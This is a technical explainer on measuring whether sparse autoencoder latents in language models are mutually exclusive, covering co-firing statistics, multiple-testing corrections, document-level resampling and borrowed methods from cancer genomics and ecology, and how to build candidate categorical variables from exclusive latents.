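# Mutually exclusive and anti-correlated groups of sparse autoencoder latents

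## Sparse autoencoder latents and what it means for two of them to exclude each other

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers attach to a larger one, usually a language model, to make its inner workings easier to understand. It converts the numbers the model computes at some point in its processing into a short list of active units, called latents. Many latents respond to something a person can name, such as French text or the Golden Gate Bridge. Some latents are rarely active together. For example, in a billion words of text, a latent for French and a latent for Japanese may never be active on the same word. This could be because the model has a single variable for the language of the text, with French and Japanese as two of its values, but the pattern also depends partly on how the autoencoder learned those latents.

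### Activations and features

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Between one layer and the next the token exists as an activation vector, a list of several hundred to many thousand numbers. No single number in the list need mean anything. Researchers mostly work from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that the meaningful units are directions in the space of all such vectors. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, put it in the form that most later work has taken over. Call any property of the input that the model represents a feature. Each feature i has a direction aᵢ, and the activation vector x is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength zᵢ of its feature on that token:

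x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Most of the strengths are zero. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) suggests that the sum for the token "Canada" might include directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

The linear representation hypothesis holds only in part. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are) and lists counterexamples to the strong version, such as the days of the week, which lie around a circle in GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version almost certainly false for today's language models, but defends linear tools for features that a direction approximates well.

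Results also depend on which feature one looks for. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, distinguished black discs from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but reached 99% when trained to distinguish "my" discs from "yours". The alternatives of a categorical variable in a model may therefore not be the ones a person would write down.

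A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, far fewer than the number of features a language model seems to need. But Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. They also trained small networks on artificial data and found that the networks represented more features than they had dimensions, provided each feature was absent most of the time. This is called superposition, and it causes interference, in which a feature that is present makes others with overlapping directions look slightly present or more firmly absent.

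*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives bounds on the number of neurons needed to store m features when at most k are active at once and a linear readout must recover every feature to a fixed accuracy. A number of neurons proportional to k² log m is enough, and not many fewer will do. For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of neurons, but doubling k roughly quadruples the neurons required.

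### How an autoencoder encodes an activation

Given only x, an SAE approximates it as a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by a strength. The encoder computes a vector f with one entry per latent, and the decoder turns f into the approximation x̂.

f = σ(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

Training sets the matrices E and D and the constant vectors b and c. The function σ sets most entries of f to zero, and a latent fires on a token when its entry is above zero. When latent i fires, it adds column i of D, called its decoder direction, to the reconstruction, scaled by its activation fᵢ. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4. The average number of latents that fire per token, written L0, is usually in the tens or low hundreds. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use "latent" for the unit and "feature"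 for the concept it may capture. The distinction matters here because a latent can track its feature poorly or track no feature at all.

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus, in some designs, a penalty S for using too many latents:

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The original design uses the ReLU function for σ, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and penalizes the L1 norm of the activations, which here is their sum. Because this penalty grows with the size of each activation as well as with the number of active latents, activations come out too small. Halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction would also lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so these designs usually fix decoder directions at length one.

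Gao and colleagues' TopK method drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries on each token. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to a whole batch instead, so n tokens share n × k active latents. In one of the paper's autoencoders, some tokens activated a single latent and others more than 80. After training, BatchTopK replaces this limit with a fixed threshold. JumpReLU, introduced for SAEs in *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), gives each latent its own threshold from the start of training. It zeroes values below the threshold, leaves values above it unchanged, and penalises the number of active latents directly. That number provides no gradient for training, so the method approximates one for values close to the threshold.

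A small example shows how far the choice of method decides what fires. Take two-dimensional activations and three latents, with decoder directions (1, 0) for French, (0, 1) for questions and (−0.6, 0.8) for Japanese. Let the encoder use the same directions, with b = 0 and every entry of c equal to −0.5. A token in a French question has the activation x = (3, 1). Before σ, the three latents have these values:

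- French: 3 − 0.5 = 2.5
- question: 1 − 0.5 = 0.5
- Japanese: −1.8 + 0.8 − 0.5 = −1.5

Under ReLU, the French and question latents both fire, and the reconstruction is (2.5, 0.5), short of (3, 1). Under TopK with k = 1, only the French latent fires, and the reconstruction is (2.5, 0). A JumpReLU threshold of 1 has the same effect. Under BatchTopK with k = 1, the result depends on the rest of the batch. If the only other token has activation (0.9, 0.2), its largest latent value is 0.4. BatchTopK keeps the two largest values in the batch, which both belong to the French question, so both of its latents fire. With the same weights, the two latents therefore fire together under ReLU and, with this batch, under BatchTopK, but not under TopK or JumpReLU.

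The Japanese latent is inactive partly because its direction and the French direction point somewhat away from each other, so the French part of the activation contributes −1.8 to the Japanese latent's total. Without that contribution, the total would be 0.3 and the latent would fire under ReLU. Garg and colleagues call this negative interference.

### Co-firing, lift and exclusion

Two latents co-fire on a token if both are active on it. To measure how often that happens, one runs the model over a large body of text and sorts the tokens into four cells. Here are invented counts for a million tokens:

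| | Japanese latent fires | Japanese latent silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| French latent fires | 2 | 19,998 | 20,000 |
| French latent silent | 9,998 | 970,002 | 980,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

If the latents were independent, the share of tokens with both would be the product of their separate shares, 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, or 200 tokens. The table has 2. Lift is the observed rate divided by the expected one:

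lift = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

The lift in the table is 2/200, or 0.01. Two latents that fire independently have an expected lift of 1, and a lift below 1 means they are anti-correlated. A lift near 0 means they are mutually exclusive, provided there was enough text for co-firing to show up. If two latents each fire on 100 tokens in a million, the expected number of chance co-firings in those million tokens is only 0.01, so a count of zero is not evidence that they exclude each other.

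That proviso matters because sparse latents rarely fire on the same token anyway. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) studied an SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 41 on Google's small model Gemma-2-2b. The average latent in that SAE fires on about 0.25% of tokens. Two independent latents that each fire at that rate would fire together on six or seven tokens in a million.

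Researchers also build other measures from the same four cells. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies a normalised form of pointwise mutual information, which is the logarithm of lift, to latents that occur in the same document. Li and colleagues tried five measures of co-firing and found that the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, best matched the geometry of decoder directions.

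Phi is a poor guide to exclusion. It is −0.0142 for the table above and would be −0.0144 if the latents never co-fired. For latents with firing rates p and q, its lowest possible value is −√(pq / ((1 − p)(1 − q))), which is close to zero when both latents fire rarely. It reaches −1 only if each latent fires on exactly the tokens where the other does not. Changes in firing rates alone can change phi for a pair that never co-fires, although *MetaSAEs* (2026), which uses phi to judge a new training method, argues that such changes cannot affect it.

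Any figure for co-firing should also be reported with its activation threshold and unit of text. Li and colleagues counted a latent as firing only if its activation was above 1, and two latents as co-occurring if both fired anywhere in the same block of 256 tokens. The French and Japanese latents would then co-occur throughout a French–Japanese phrasebook, even if they never fired on the same token. Blocks work well for questions about documents. When Li and colleagues used them to sort their latents into two groups, one group was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose.

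### Categorical variables and families of features

Exclusion is a relation between two latents, but people usually want to make a claim about a larger group and about the model. A one-of-K variable takes at most one of K values at a time. Its one-hot code is a list of K entries with a 1 for the current value and 0 everywhere else, so the second of four values is (0, 1, 0, 0). If the variable can be inactive, its "none" state is (0, 0, 0, 0). The language of a token requires this state because a numeral or a bracket may belong to no particular language, while a square on an Othello board doesn't because it is always empty, mine or yours.

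Any two entries of a one-hot code have a lift of exactly 0, with or without a "none" state, so checking pairs will not reveal whether the code has one. The firing rates of all K entries add up to 1 if some value always holds, and to less than 1 if the variable is sometimes inactive. A one-of-K variable also does not have to occupy K separate directions in the model. For example, the models in the survey by Lee and colleagues represent the seven days of the week in a circle.

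Many features also form hierarchies, in which a child feature is present only when its parent is. Siblings are children of the same parent. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark of artificial activations whose true features are known, gives the example that a golden retriever is a dog and a dog is an animal. "Dog" and "bird" are then siblings under "animal". The benchmark's data generator sets a child's strength to zero whenever its parent is absent. It can also make siblings exclusive by keeping one at random when several would be active and switching off the rest.

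Siblings need not be exclusive. "Puppy" and "brown dog" are both children of "dog", and a brown puppy is an instance of each. Exclusivity also depends on the unit being classified, since no animal is both a dog and a bird, but a photograph can contain one of each. The view that needs testing is that French and Japanese are exclusive siblings under a parent such as "text in a human language".

### Why French and Japanese latents might stay apart

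Suppose that a French latent and a Japanese latent have a lift near zero over a very large body of text. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, asks of any odd pattern in an SAE whether it reflects the network or a distortion that the SAE imposes. With languages there is the text to consider too. People mostly write in one language at a time, so the two features would seldom meet whatever the model did with them. More than one of the following explanations may hold for the same pair:

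- The model has a one-of-K variable for language, and each latent tracks one of its values.
- The model has separate French and Japanese features, and ordinary text seldom calls for both on one token.
- Both latents are rare, and the sample is too small for a count of zero to mean anything.
- One latent is really a general one that stays silent wherever the more specific latent fires and supplies the general direction itself (absorption).
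- A larger dictionary has replaced one broad latent with several narrow ones that divide up its tokens (feature splitting).
- The limit on L0 leaves no room for the weaker latent, or a badly chosen L0 has mixed features together during training.
- The latents are pieces of a single feature with a curved shape, and each covers its own stretch of the curve.

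## Testing whether two latents co-fire less than chance predicts

To tell real exclusion from too little text, one counts the co-firings, calculates how many to expect by chance, and puts an upper bound on the lift. The arithmetic is simple, but it takes more care to decide what to count and to allow for neighbouring tokens not being independent observations.

### Unit, corpus and threshold

The unit for counting co-firing should match the claim. A claim that a model assigns one language to each token should be tested on tokens. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) studies what a set of preferred and rejected responses teaches a model, so it pools each latent over a whole prompt or response. Two latents that exclude each other at that level never fire in the same response, which is a much stronger condition than never firing on the same token.

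Larger units also raise firing rates. A latent that fires independently on 0.25% of tokens would fire somewhere in 47% of 256-token blocks. Real latents fire in bursts, so the true figure is lower. Larger units also leave fewer observations. Li and colleagues took at most four such blocks from each of 50,000 documents, so about 50 million tokens gave at most 200,000 observations.

The corpus must contain plenty of text on which each latent fires, and ideally some on which both could. It should exclude the special start-of-text markers that many models use. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom, who studied groups of co-firing latents in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2b, found that the start marker drove much of the co-firing in Gemma and excluded that marker. In sequences of 128 tokens, two latents that both fire on the marker would co-fire about 7,800 times per million tokens, enough to hide any exclusion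 in the text itself.

Several groups set the firing threshold above zero to remove noise. Clarke and colleagues used a threshold of 1.5 for GPT-2 Small. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, found that maximum activations differ too much between latents for a single threshold to work, so they counted a latent as firing only when it reached at least 20% of its own maximum. Under BatchTopK, whether a latent fires depends on the rest of the batch, so *MetaSAEs* fitted a fixed threshold to each latent on 5 million tokens, choosing the value that best reproduced its BatchTopK firing rate.

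A high activation threshold can make two latents look mutually exclusive when they are not. If a Japanese latent fires weakly wherever a French latent fires strongly, discarding weak activations removes every co-firing. A high threshold also leaves less data, since halving both firing rates cuts the expected number of co-firings to a quarter. It is best to count co-firings at a threshold of zero, repeat the count at one or two higher thresholds, and report all the counts.

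### Expected co-firings and a bound on lift

Two independent latents with firing rates p₁ and p₂ are expected to co-fire on E = N · p₁ · p₂ of N tokens. When both latents are rare, the number of co-firings is roughly Poisson, so the probability of seeing none is about e^(−E). Given how often each latent fired, the exact distribution is hypergeometric. Mainali, Slud and colleagues (2022), in *A better index for analysis of co-occurrence and similarity*, argue that this is the only correct distribution for two species that settle independently on a set of interchangeable sites. At the firing rates of most latents, the Poisson and hypergeometric distributions give nearly the same probabilities.

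A count of zero limits how large the lift can be, though it never proves that the lift is zero. If the true lift is L, the expected count is L · E and the probability of a zero count is e^(−L·E). This probability falls to 5% when L · E is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the lift is about 3/E. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Firing rates | Tokens | Expected co-firings | Probability of zero by chance | Upper bound on lift after a zero |
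|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.37 | 3.0 |
| 0.5% and 0.5% | 65,024 | 1.6 | 0.20 | 1.8 |
| 0.5% and 0.5% | 1,000,000 | 25 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| 2% and 1% | 1,000,000 | 200 | 10⁻⁸⁷ | 0.015 |

The 65,024 tokens in the second row come from 512 sequences of 128 tokens, with the start markers removed. A zero in that row is compatible with two latents that co-fire almost twice as often as chance predicts. When the count is small but above zero, the upper Poisson limit for that count replaces the 3. The French and Japanese latents co-fired 2 times against 200 expected. The one-sided 95% limit for a count of 2 is 6.3, so their lift is at most about 0.03.

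The number of pairs that "never" co-fire therefore depends heavily on how much text is sampled. Balcells and colleagues compared latents in adjacent layers of GPT-2 Small and treated ten or fewer co-firings as never. For layers 4 and 5, at least 96% of pairs never co-fired in 2 million tokens, and 86% in 10 million. Clarke and colleagues used a better baseline, comparing observed rates with p₁ · p₂, and found that many pairs co-fire far more rarely than independence predicts. They examined the distribution across all pairs but did not test individual pairs.

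Ecologists have the same difficulty with species that never share a site. Mainali and Slud (2025), in *CooccurrenceAffinity*, estimate association by the logarithm of the odds ratio, which goes to minus infinity when the co-occurrence count is at its minimum. Their software substitutes a large finite number that depends only on N, but they warn against interpreting it and recommend reporting the finite end of a one-sided 95% interval. For rare latents, this advice is practically the same as the rule of three, because the odds ratio and the lift are nearly equal (0.0097 and 0.0100 for the French and Japanese latents).

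### Testing every pair in a dictionary

Searching a dictionary for exclusive pairs requires a test for each pair of latents. The autoencoders that Balcells and colleagues used have 24,576 latents per layer, or about 302 million pairs. At a 5% significance level, chance alone could produce about 15 million false discoveries. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which leaves a threshold of about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each pair. A pair that never co-fires meets that threshold only if e^(−E) is below it, so its expected co-firing count E must be above about 22.5.

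On a million tokens, each latent must then fire on at least 0.47% of them, while on a billion tokens 0.015% is enough. Choosing fewer pairs in advance helps only modestly, because the required count depends on the logarithm of the number of tests. It is 18.3 for all pairs among 3,000 latents, 8.2 for all pairs among 20, and 3.0 for a single pair. The choice must not depend on the co-firing counts. Restricting the search to latents with high firing rates is valid, but correcting for only 190 pairs is invalid if the 20 latents were picked because they never co-fired.

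A less strict approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false results among those reported. *A novel independence test for somatic alterations in cancer* (Canisius, Martens and Wessels, 2016) points out that the usual procedures for this are too strict with counts, because they assume that p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 when there is no real effect, while p-values from small counts cluster near 1. The paper used a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure adapted to counts.

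Searching on one half of the documents and testing on the other half also guards against selection bias. Bhalla and colleagues use a looser check, keeping an effect if it has the same sign on two disjoint halves of the data. Noise passes about half the time, so this check can shorten a list of effects but cannot replace a statistical test.

With enough text, two latents can co-fire significantly less than chance predicts without being close to mutually exclusive. *MetaSAEs* counted co-firings over 35 million tokens with 20,480 latents and an L0 of 64, so the average latent fired on 0.31% of tokens and two such latents should co-fire about 342 times. A count of 222 would survive a Bonferroni correction over every pair in the dictionary, although its lift of 0.65 is far from exclusion. A claim of mutual exclusion should therefore rest on the upper confidence bound on the lift. A pair that never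 co-fires needs an expected count of about 225 to bring that bound below 0.1 if the bounds are to hold for every pair simultaneously.

### Why correlation hides exclusion

The narrow range of the phi coefficient for rare latents follows from its formula:

φ = (P(A and B) − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

The correlation is lowest when P(A and B) is as small as possible, which is zero unless the two firing rates add up to more than 1. Setting P(A and B) to zero gives −√(p₁p₂ / ((1 − p₁)(1 − p₂))), or −p/(1 − p) when both latents have the same firing rate p. Two latents that each fire on 1% of tokens therefore cannot have a correlation below about −0.01. Over a million tokens, they should co-fire about 100 times by chance, so never co-firing would be overwhelming evidence of exclusion, even though the correlation would be close to zero.

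When two latents fire at the same rate p, phi is (lift − 1) · p/(1 − p), so it depends on both the strength of the exclusion and how common the latents are. The median pair in *MetaSAEs* has a phi of about −0.0005. Two latents would get that score if each fired on 0.05% of tokens and they never co-fired, or if each fired at the average rate of 0.31% and their lift was 0.84.

About 76% of the 209 million pairs in *MetaSAEs* have a phi below zero, while the positive values reach about 0.13. Slight anti-correlation is therefore normal for pairs in that dictionary and needs no special explanation. Lift with an interval distinguishes it from exclusion, which phi hardly does.

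Phi works better for common latents because it can fall further below zero. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) calls a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. The lowest possible phi is −0.11 for two latents that each fire on 10% of tokens, and −1 for two that each fire on 50%. Phi also works better over large units of text, where latents fire in a larger share of units. If two latents each fire in 47% of blocks, the lowest possible phi is near −0.9, so phi can reveal exclusion at the block level that would not show up at the token level.

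Other similarity scores cannot detect exclusion at all. The Jaccard index divides the number of tokens where both latents fire by the number where at least one does, so it is zero for every pair that never co-fires, whether chance predicted 200 co-firings or none. Balcells and colleagues were looking for related latents, so they set every similarity score below 0.1 to zero before analysing their results. A matrix stored after such thresholding cannot be used to look for exclusion.

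### Tokens in the same document are not independent

The calculations so far treat N tokens as N independent observations, but latents for a language or a topic tend to fire many times in a few documents and not at all in the rest. Suppose that, in a thousand documents of a thousand tokens each, a French latent fires on every token of ten documents and a Japanese latent fires on every token of ten others. Each latent then fires on 1% of a million tokens, so we would expect 100 co-firings by chance, and the probability of seeing none is about 10⁻⁴³. If we count documents instead, the expected number of overlaps is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.1 and the probability of seeing none is 0.90, so counting tokens greatly overstates the evidence that the two latents exclude each other.

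*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) offers a way to see which latents have this problem. It measures how often a latent fires in both of two adjacent chunks of a document, then subtracts the rate for length-matched pairs of chunks from different documents. The paper averages this difference over latents, but here it should be computed for each latent separately. If the difference is close to zero relative to the latent's firing rate, token counts are probably safe at that distance. If it is large, the test should resample whole documents.

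A permutation test does this as follows:

1. Cut one passage of the same length from each document, and record where each latent fires.
2. Leave the French latent's records in place and deal the Japanese latent's records out at random among the passages, each record staying in one piece.
3. Count the co-firings, and repeat several thousand times.
4. Compare the real count with these shuffled counts.

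The shuffling breaks any link between the two latents but keeps the bursts within each record. In the example above, about 90% of the shuffles would produce no co-firings either. However, ten thousand shuffles cannot give a p-value below about 10⁻⁴, and reaching the Bonferroni level for a dictionary of 24,576 latents would take some six billion shuffles per pair. Permutation is therefore more useful for testing a shortlist of pairs on documents that were not used to choose it.

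The bootstrap gives an interval around the lift by repeatedly drawing documents at random with replacement and recomputing the lift. It fails when the co-firing count is zero, because every redrawn sample also has a count of zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. The rule of three still works in that case if the expected count is calculated from documents instead of tokens.

### Exclusion between documents and within them

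A low lift can arise because two latents seldom fire in the same document, or because they fire on different tokens of the documents they share. To separate these, let n_d be the number of tokens in document d, and let a_d and b_d be the numbers of tokens on which each latent fires there. If the latents were independent inside each document, the expected number of co-firings would be

W = Σ a_d · b_d / n_d

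With O for the observed number, the lift splits into two factors:

O / E = (W / E) × (O / W)

The factor W/E measures exclusion between documents, and O/W measures exclusion within them. Suppose the French and Japanese latents, which co-fire 2 times when 200 are expected, share only one document, a 1,000-token phrasebook in which each fires on 200 tokens. W is then 200 × 200 / 1,000 = 40. The between-document lift W/E is 40/200 = 0.2, and the within-document lift O/W is 2/40 = 0.05. Their product is the overall lift, 0.01.

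To test the within-document factor, one can shift one latent's record by a random distance within each document, wrapping around at the end, and count co-firings again. This preserves the latent's bursts, and the average count over all possible shifts is exactly W. But all the evidence here comes from a single phrasebook, and running more shifts doesn't add documents. If the two latents never fire in the same document, W is zero and the corpus gives no information about what would happen in text containing what both respond to. Code-switched text is useful here because it mixes languages within a document.

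A pair may also look exclusive because of other latents. A latent for Japanese punctuation may have a low lift with a French latent only because it fires alongside a Japanese one. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) addresses this by fitting an Ising model to all the latents together. The model has one parameter per latent to account for its firing rate, and a coupling J for each pair that measures the association left after accounting for the other latents. Strongly negative couplings indicate mutual exclusion. With only two latents, J is a quarter of the log odds ratio, or about −1.2 for the French and Japanese pair. J therefore also goes to minus infinity when the pair never fires together, unless the fitting method limits it.

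### What cancer genomics and ecology do about uneven base rates

Cancer researchers look for pairs of genes that are seldom both mutated in the same tumour. Such genes often belong to one biological pathway, where a second mutation adds little to the effect of the first. A common method is Fisher's exact test, which uses the hypergeometric distribution and treats every tumour as equally likely to carry a given mutation. *Systematic identification of cancer driving signaling pathways*, which itself uses a hypergeometric test, notes that this assumption can fail for hypermutated tumours, which carry unusually many mutations. These tumours add overlaps to every pair of genes and so hide exclusion.

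Canisius and colleagues built a test called DISCOVER that gives gene i its own mutation probability in each tumour j:

p_ij = 1 / (1 + e^(μ_i + λ_j))

The values μ_i and λ_j make the expected totals match the observed ones for every gene and every tumour. The expected overlap of two genes is the sum over tumours of the product of their probabilities. In 3,386 tumours of 12 cancer types, DISCOVER found 181 mutually exclusive pairs at a false discovery rate of 1%. A binomial test that ignored differences between tumours found three. The binomial test erred in the other direction for co-occurrence, finding 21,627 pairs where DISCOVER found none.

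Under ReLU, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, some tokens activate many more latents than others. Suppose half the tokens have 20 active latents and half have 100, and every latent's firing rate rises in proportion. Two latents with an average rate of 0.5% should then co-fire 36 times in a million tokens, but N · p₁ · p₂ gives 25. A pair that co-fires 25 times therefore looks independent by that formula, although its lift is 0.69 relative to the correct expected count of 36. Correcting for this takes little compute, because all tokens with the same number of active latents share one value of λ.

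Canisius and colleagues also fitted the probabilities separately for each cancer type, because two genes might otherwise appear exclusive when each is just a marker of a different type. Fitting separately by document or by language prevents the same error for latents. DISCOVER's significance calculation does not carry over, because it treats tumours as independent and tokens from the same document are not. For tokens, one would keep DISCOVER's expected counts and calculate significance by resampling documents.

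When species avoid sharing sites, ecologists call the pattern of presences and absences a checkerboard. They usually measure it with the C-score, which multiplies the number of sites that have only the first species by the number that have only the second. *Co‐occurrence patterns in a diverse arboreal ant community* divides this by the product of the two species' totals to correct for how common they are. The corrected score still suits latents badly because, like phi, it differs little between exclusion and independence. It is 0.9997 for the French and Japanese pair and would be 0.970 if they were independent.

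The null models are more useful. *Co‐Occurrence Patterns of Aquatic Macroinvertebrates in Laurentian Great Lakes Coastal Wetlands* compared the real table of species and sites with 5,000 random tables that kept both the number of sites per species and the number of species per site. *Guild Structure in Coral Reef Fishes* did the same with 10,000. The equivalent for latents is to shuffle which ones fire on which tokens while keeping each latent's total and the number of latents active on each token. A simpler version keeps only the species totals and treats all sites as equally likely. *Historical dynamics and current environmental effects*, a study of New World monkeys, recommends this version for homogeneous communities. It nearly suits TopK, where every token has at most k active latents and usually exactly k. Neither version preserves bursts within documents, so both still need the document-level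 check.

Ecologists also disagree about what a checkerboard means. Two species may compete, or they may simply need different habitats, and *Environmental heterogeneity, dispersal mode, and co-occurrence in stream macroinvertebrates* notes that sorting by environment also raises the C-score. Needing different habitats is analogous to two latents firing in different kinds of documents. Only sites that suit both species can provide evidence of competition, just as only documents where both latents would be expected to fire can provide evidence of exclusion beyond differences between documents.

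The test should first be run on data where the exclusive pairs are known. The benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso has 16,384 artificial features, of which 10,880 sit in 128 trees with four children per parent. Siblings are mutually exclusive, which gives 16,128 sibling pairs. Since a child can fire only when its parent does, the descendants of different siblings also exclude each other, for a total of about 428,000 pairs that never co-fire. The share of these pairs that the test finds at a realistic sample size shows how much exclusion it would miss. To check for false alarms, each feature's firing record can be shuffled independently, which removes the exclusion, so any pair the test still flags is a false alarm.

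## Assembling exclusive pairs into a candidate categorical variable

Latents can be mutually exclusive in every pair and still be unrelated. For an experiment in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), the researchers picked eight latents that do not co-fire on natural text from a dictionary of about 16,000, and paid little attention to what the latents meant. Such sets are easy to find among rare latents, which seldom co-fire by chance. For example, ten independent latents that each fire on 0.25% of tokens would overlap on only 1.1% of the tokens where any of them fires.

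Exclusion is also not transitive. A French latent may exclude a Japanese one, and the Japanese one may exclude a latent for the letter "é", yet the French and "é" latents often fire together. One therefore has to check every pair in a proposed group.

Mutually exclusive latents may still not be alternative values of one variable. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) found that adding an adjective to a noun can turn off many of the latents that were active on the noun alone. A latent for "car" might not fire on "red car", even though a red car is still a car.

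A candidate group therefore needs a domain, a set of tokens on which its members should be alternatives. For language latents, the domain could be all words of running text in a human language, excluding code, numerals and markup.

### Coverage and overlap

Within a domain, two numbers describe how closely a group behaves like a one-of-K variable:

coverage = (tokens where at least one member fires) / (tokens in the domain)

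overlap = (tokens where two or more members fire) / (tokens where at least one member fires)

Suppose a domain has 10,000 tokens, and three latents fire on 3,000, 3,000 and 2,500 of them. Fifty tokens activate exactly two of the latents, and no token activates all three. The latents fire 8,500 times in total, but this counts 50 tokens twice, so the group covers 8,450 tokens. If the latents fired independently, the probability that none of them fires on a given token would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.3675.

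| | Observed | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| No member fires | 1,550 | 3,675 |
| Exactly one fires | 8,400 | 4,375 |
| Two or more fire | 50 | 1,950 |
| Coverage | 84.5% | 63.3% |
| Overlap | 0.6% | 30.8% |

The gap in coverage and the gap in overlap are largely the same evidence. With fixed firing rates, every time a second member fires on a covered token, one fewer firing is left to cover a new token. Coverage also shows how often any member fires. The ten rare latents above also have low overlap, but they cover only 2.5% of tokens.

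High coverage can come from a single member. If one latent fires on 8,400 of 10,000 tokens and two others fire on 25 each, with no overlap, coverage is again 84.5%. If the latents fired independently, coverage would be 84.1% and about 42 tokens would have two or more active, so there is little exclusion to explain. Each member's share of the covered tokens should appear next to the two measures.

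Coverage below 100% does not by itself count against a group. The 1,550 uncovered tokens could be in the variable's "none" state, or they could belong to values the group has no latent for. Reading a sample of these tokens is the quickest way to find out which.

Overlap can be misleadingly high when several latents represent the same value. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) trained a classifier for each part of speech and selected 498 latents that the classifiers relied on. Each part of speech depended on several latents, and 12% of the 498 were used for two or more parts of speech. If two noun latents fire together, that isn't evidence against a part-of-speech variable. One can merge them into a single member that fires whenever either does, but the decision should be based on their meaning or on separate data, because merging latents that co-fire would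 lower the overlap of any group.

Some overlap is real, though. Clarke and colleagues describe a group of latents in Gemma-2-2b that fire on the word "of" in phrases such as "one of", "some of" and "all of". These latents look like values of a quantity variable, but the "some of" and "all of" latents also fire together, and their relative strength depends on the quantity. The "some of" latent is stronger for "many of", and the "all of" latent is stronger for "almost all of". Another latent fires in every case. In an SAE with an L0 of 22 instead of about 80, a similar group was much closer to separate categories, so the overlap depends on the autoencoder as well as the model. Low overlap can also mislead, because groups produced by absorption can score well on both measures.

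### Choosing a domain without circularity

It is tempting to define the domain as the tokens where at least one member fires. Coverage is then 100% by construction, and even unrelated latents look exclusive. If all the firings of two latents fall inside a domain D, narrowing the analysis to D changes their lift as follows:

lift within D = lift over all tokens × P(D)

If two independent latents each fire on 1% of tokens, at least one of them fires on 1.99% of tokens. Restricting the domain to those tokens lowers the latents' lift from 1 to 0.02, and they overlap on only 0.5% of the domain.

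The choice of domain also changes the expected counts. Suppose the 10,000 tokens in the worked example come from a corpus of 100,000, and all three latents are inactive on the rest. If the latents were independent, we would expect about 236 tokens with two or more active over the whole corpus, against 1,950 within the domain. The observed count is 50 in both cases. An analyst who tries several domains and keeps the narrowest can therefore make the exclusivity look much stronger with the same data.

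One can avoid this by defining the domain before measuring overlap, without using the members' firing. Labels from outside the model, such as a document's language or a word's part of speech, are the safest basis. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) first fixes the set of latents that belong to a subject, then builds a graph of their co-occurrence. It compares the graph with the chapters of a textbook, which the graph was not trained to match.

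A subtler circularity arises when labels are also used to choose which latents join the group. A word in context is normally not both a noun and a verb, so a latent that accurately tracks nouns and one that accurately tracks verbs must exclude each other. Their exclusion follows from the labels and reveals nothing further about the model. Choosing members another way, or including text where two labels apply at once, is more informative.

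Bhalla and colleagues handled a similar problem when they compared preferred and rejected responses. They grouped examples by the sum of each latent's activity in the two responses, then tested the difference between the responses. Two examples on the same topic could be in the same group even if their differences pointed in opposite directions. The equivalent for exclusive latents is to propose groups by meaning or context and use co-firing only to test them.

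### Ways of proposing groups

Even 50 latents can form more than 2 million groups of five, so some method has to narrow the choice. Existing methods mostly start from similarity, which may or may not group latents that represent alternative values of the same variable.

Alternatives often appear in similar contexts, as the names of weekdays do. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) draws a graph for each of 2,048 latents from a GPT-2 Small SAE, linking tokens that appear together near the latent's strong activations. It sorts the latents into ten clusters by the shapes of their graphs and reports that some clusters are tied to particular languages and scripts.

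The method did not clearly beat simpler ones. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues labelled each latent by whether its top tokens were mostly symbols, letters, digits or a mixture, and measured purity, the share of latents that match the most common label in their cluster. Purity was 0.760 for the graphs, 0.754 for decoder directions and 0.854 for plain counts of each latent's top tokens. Symbols were apparently the most common label in every decoder cluster, so 0.754 may be no better than putting every latent in one cluster. Clustering by token counts would also tend to separate French and Japanese latents, which share few tokens, although the aim here is to group them together.

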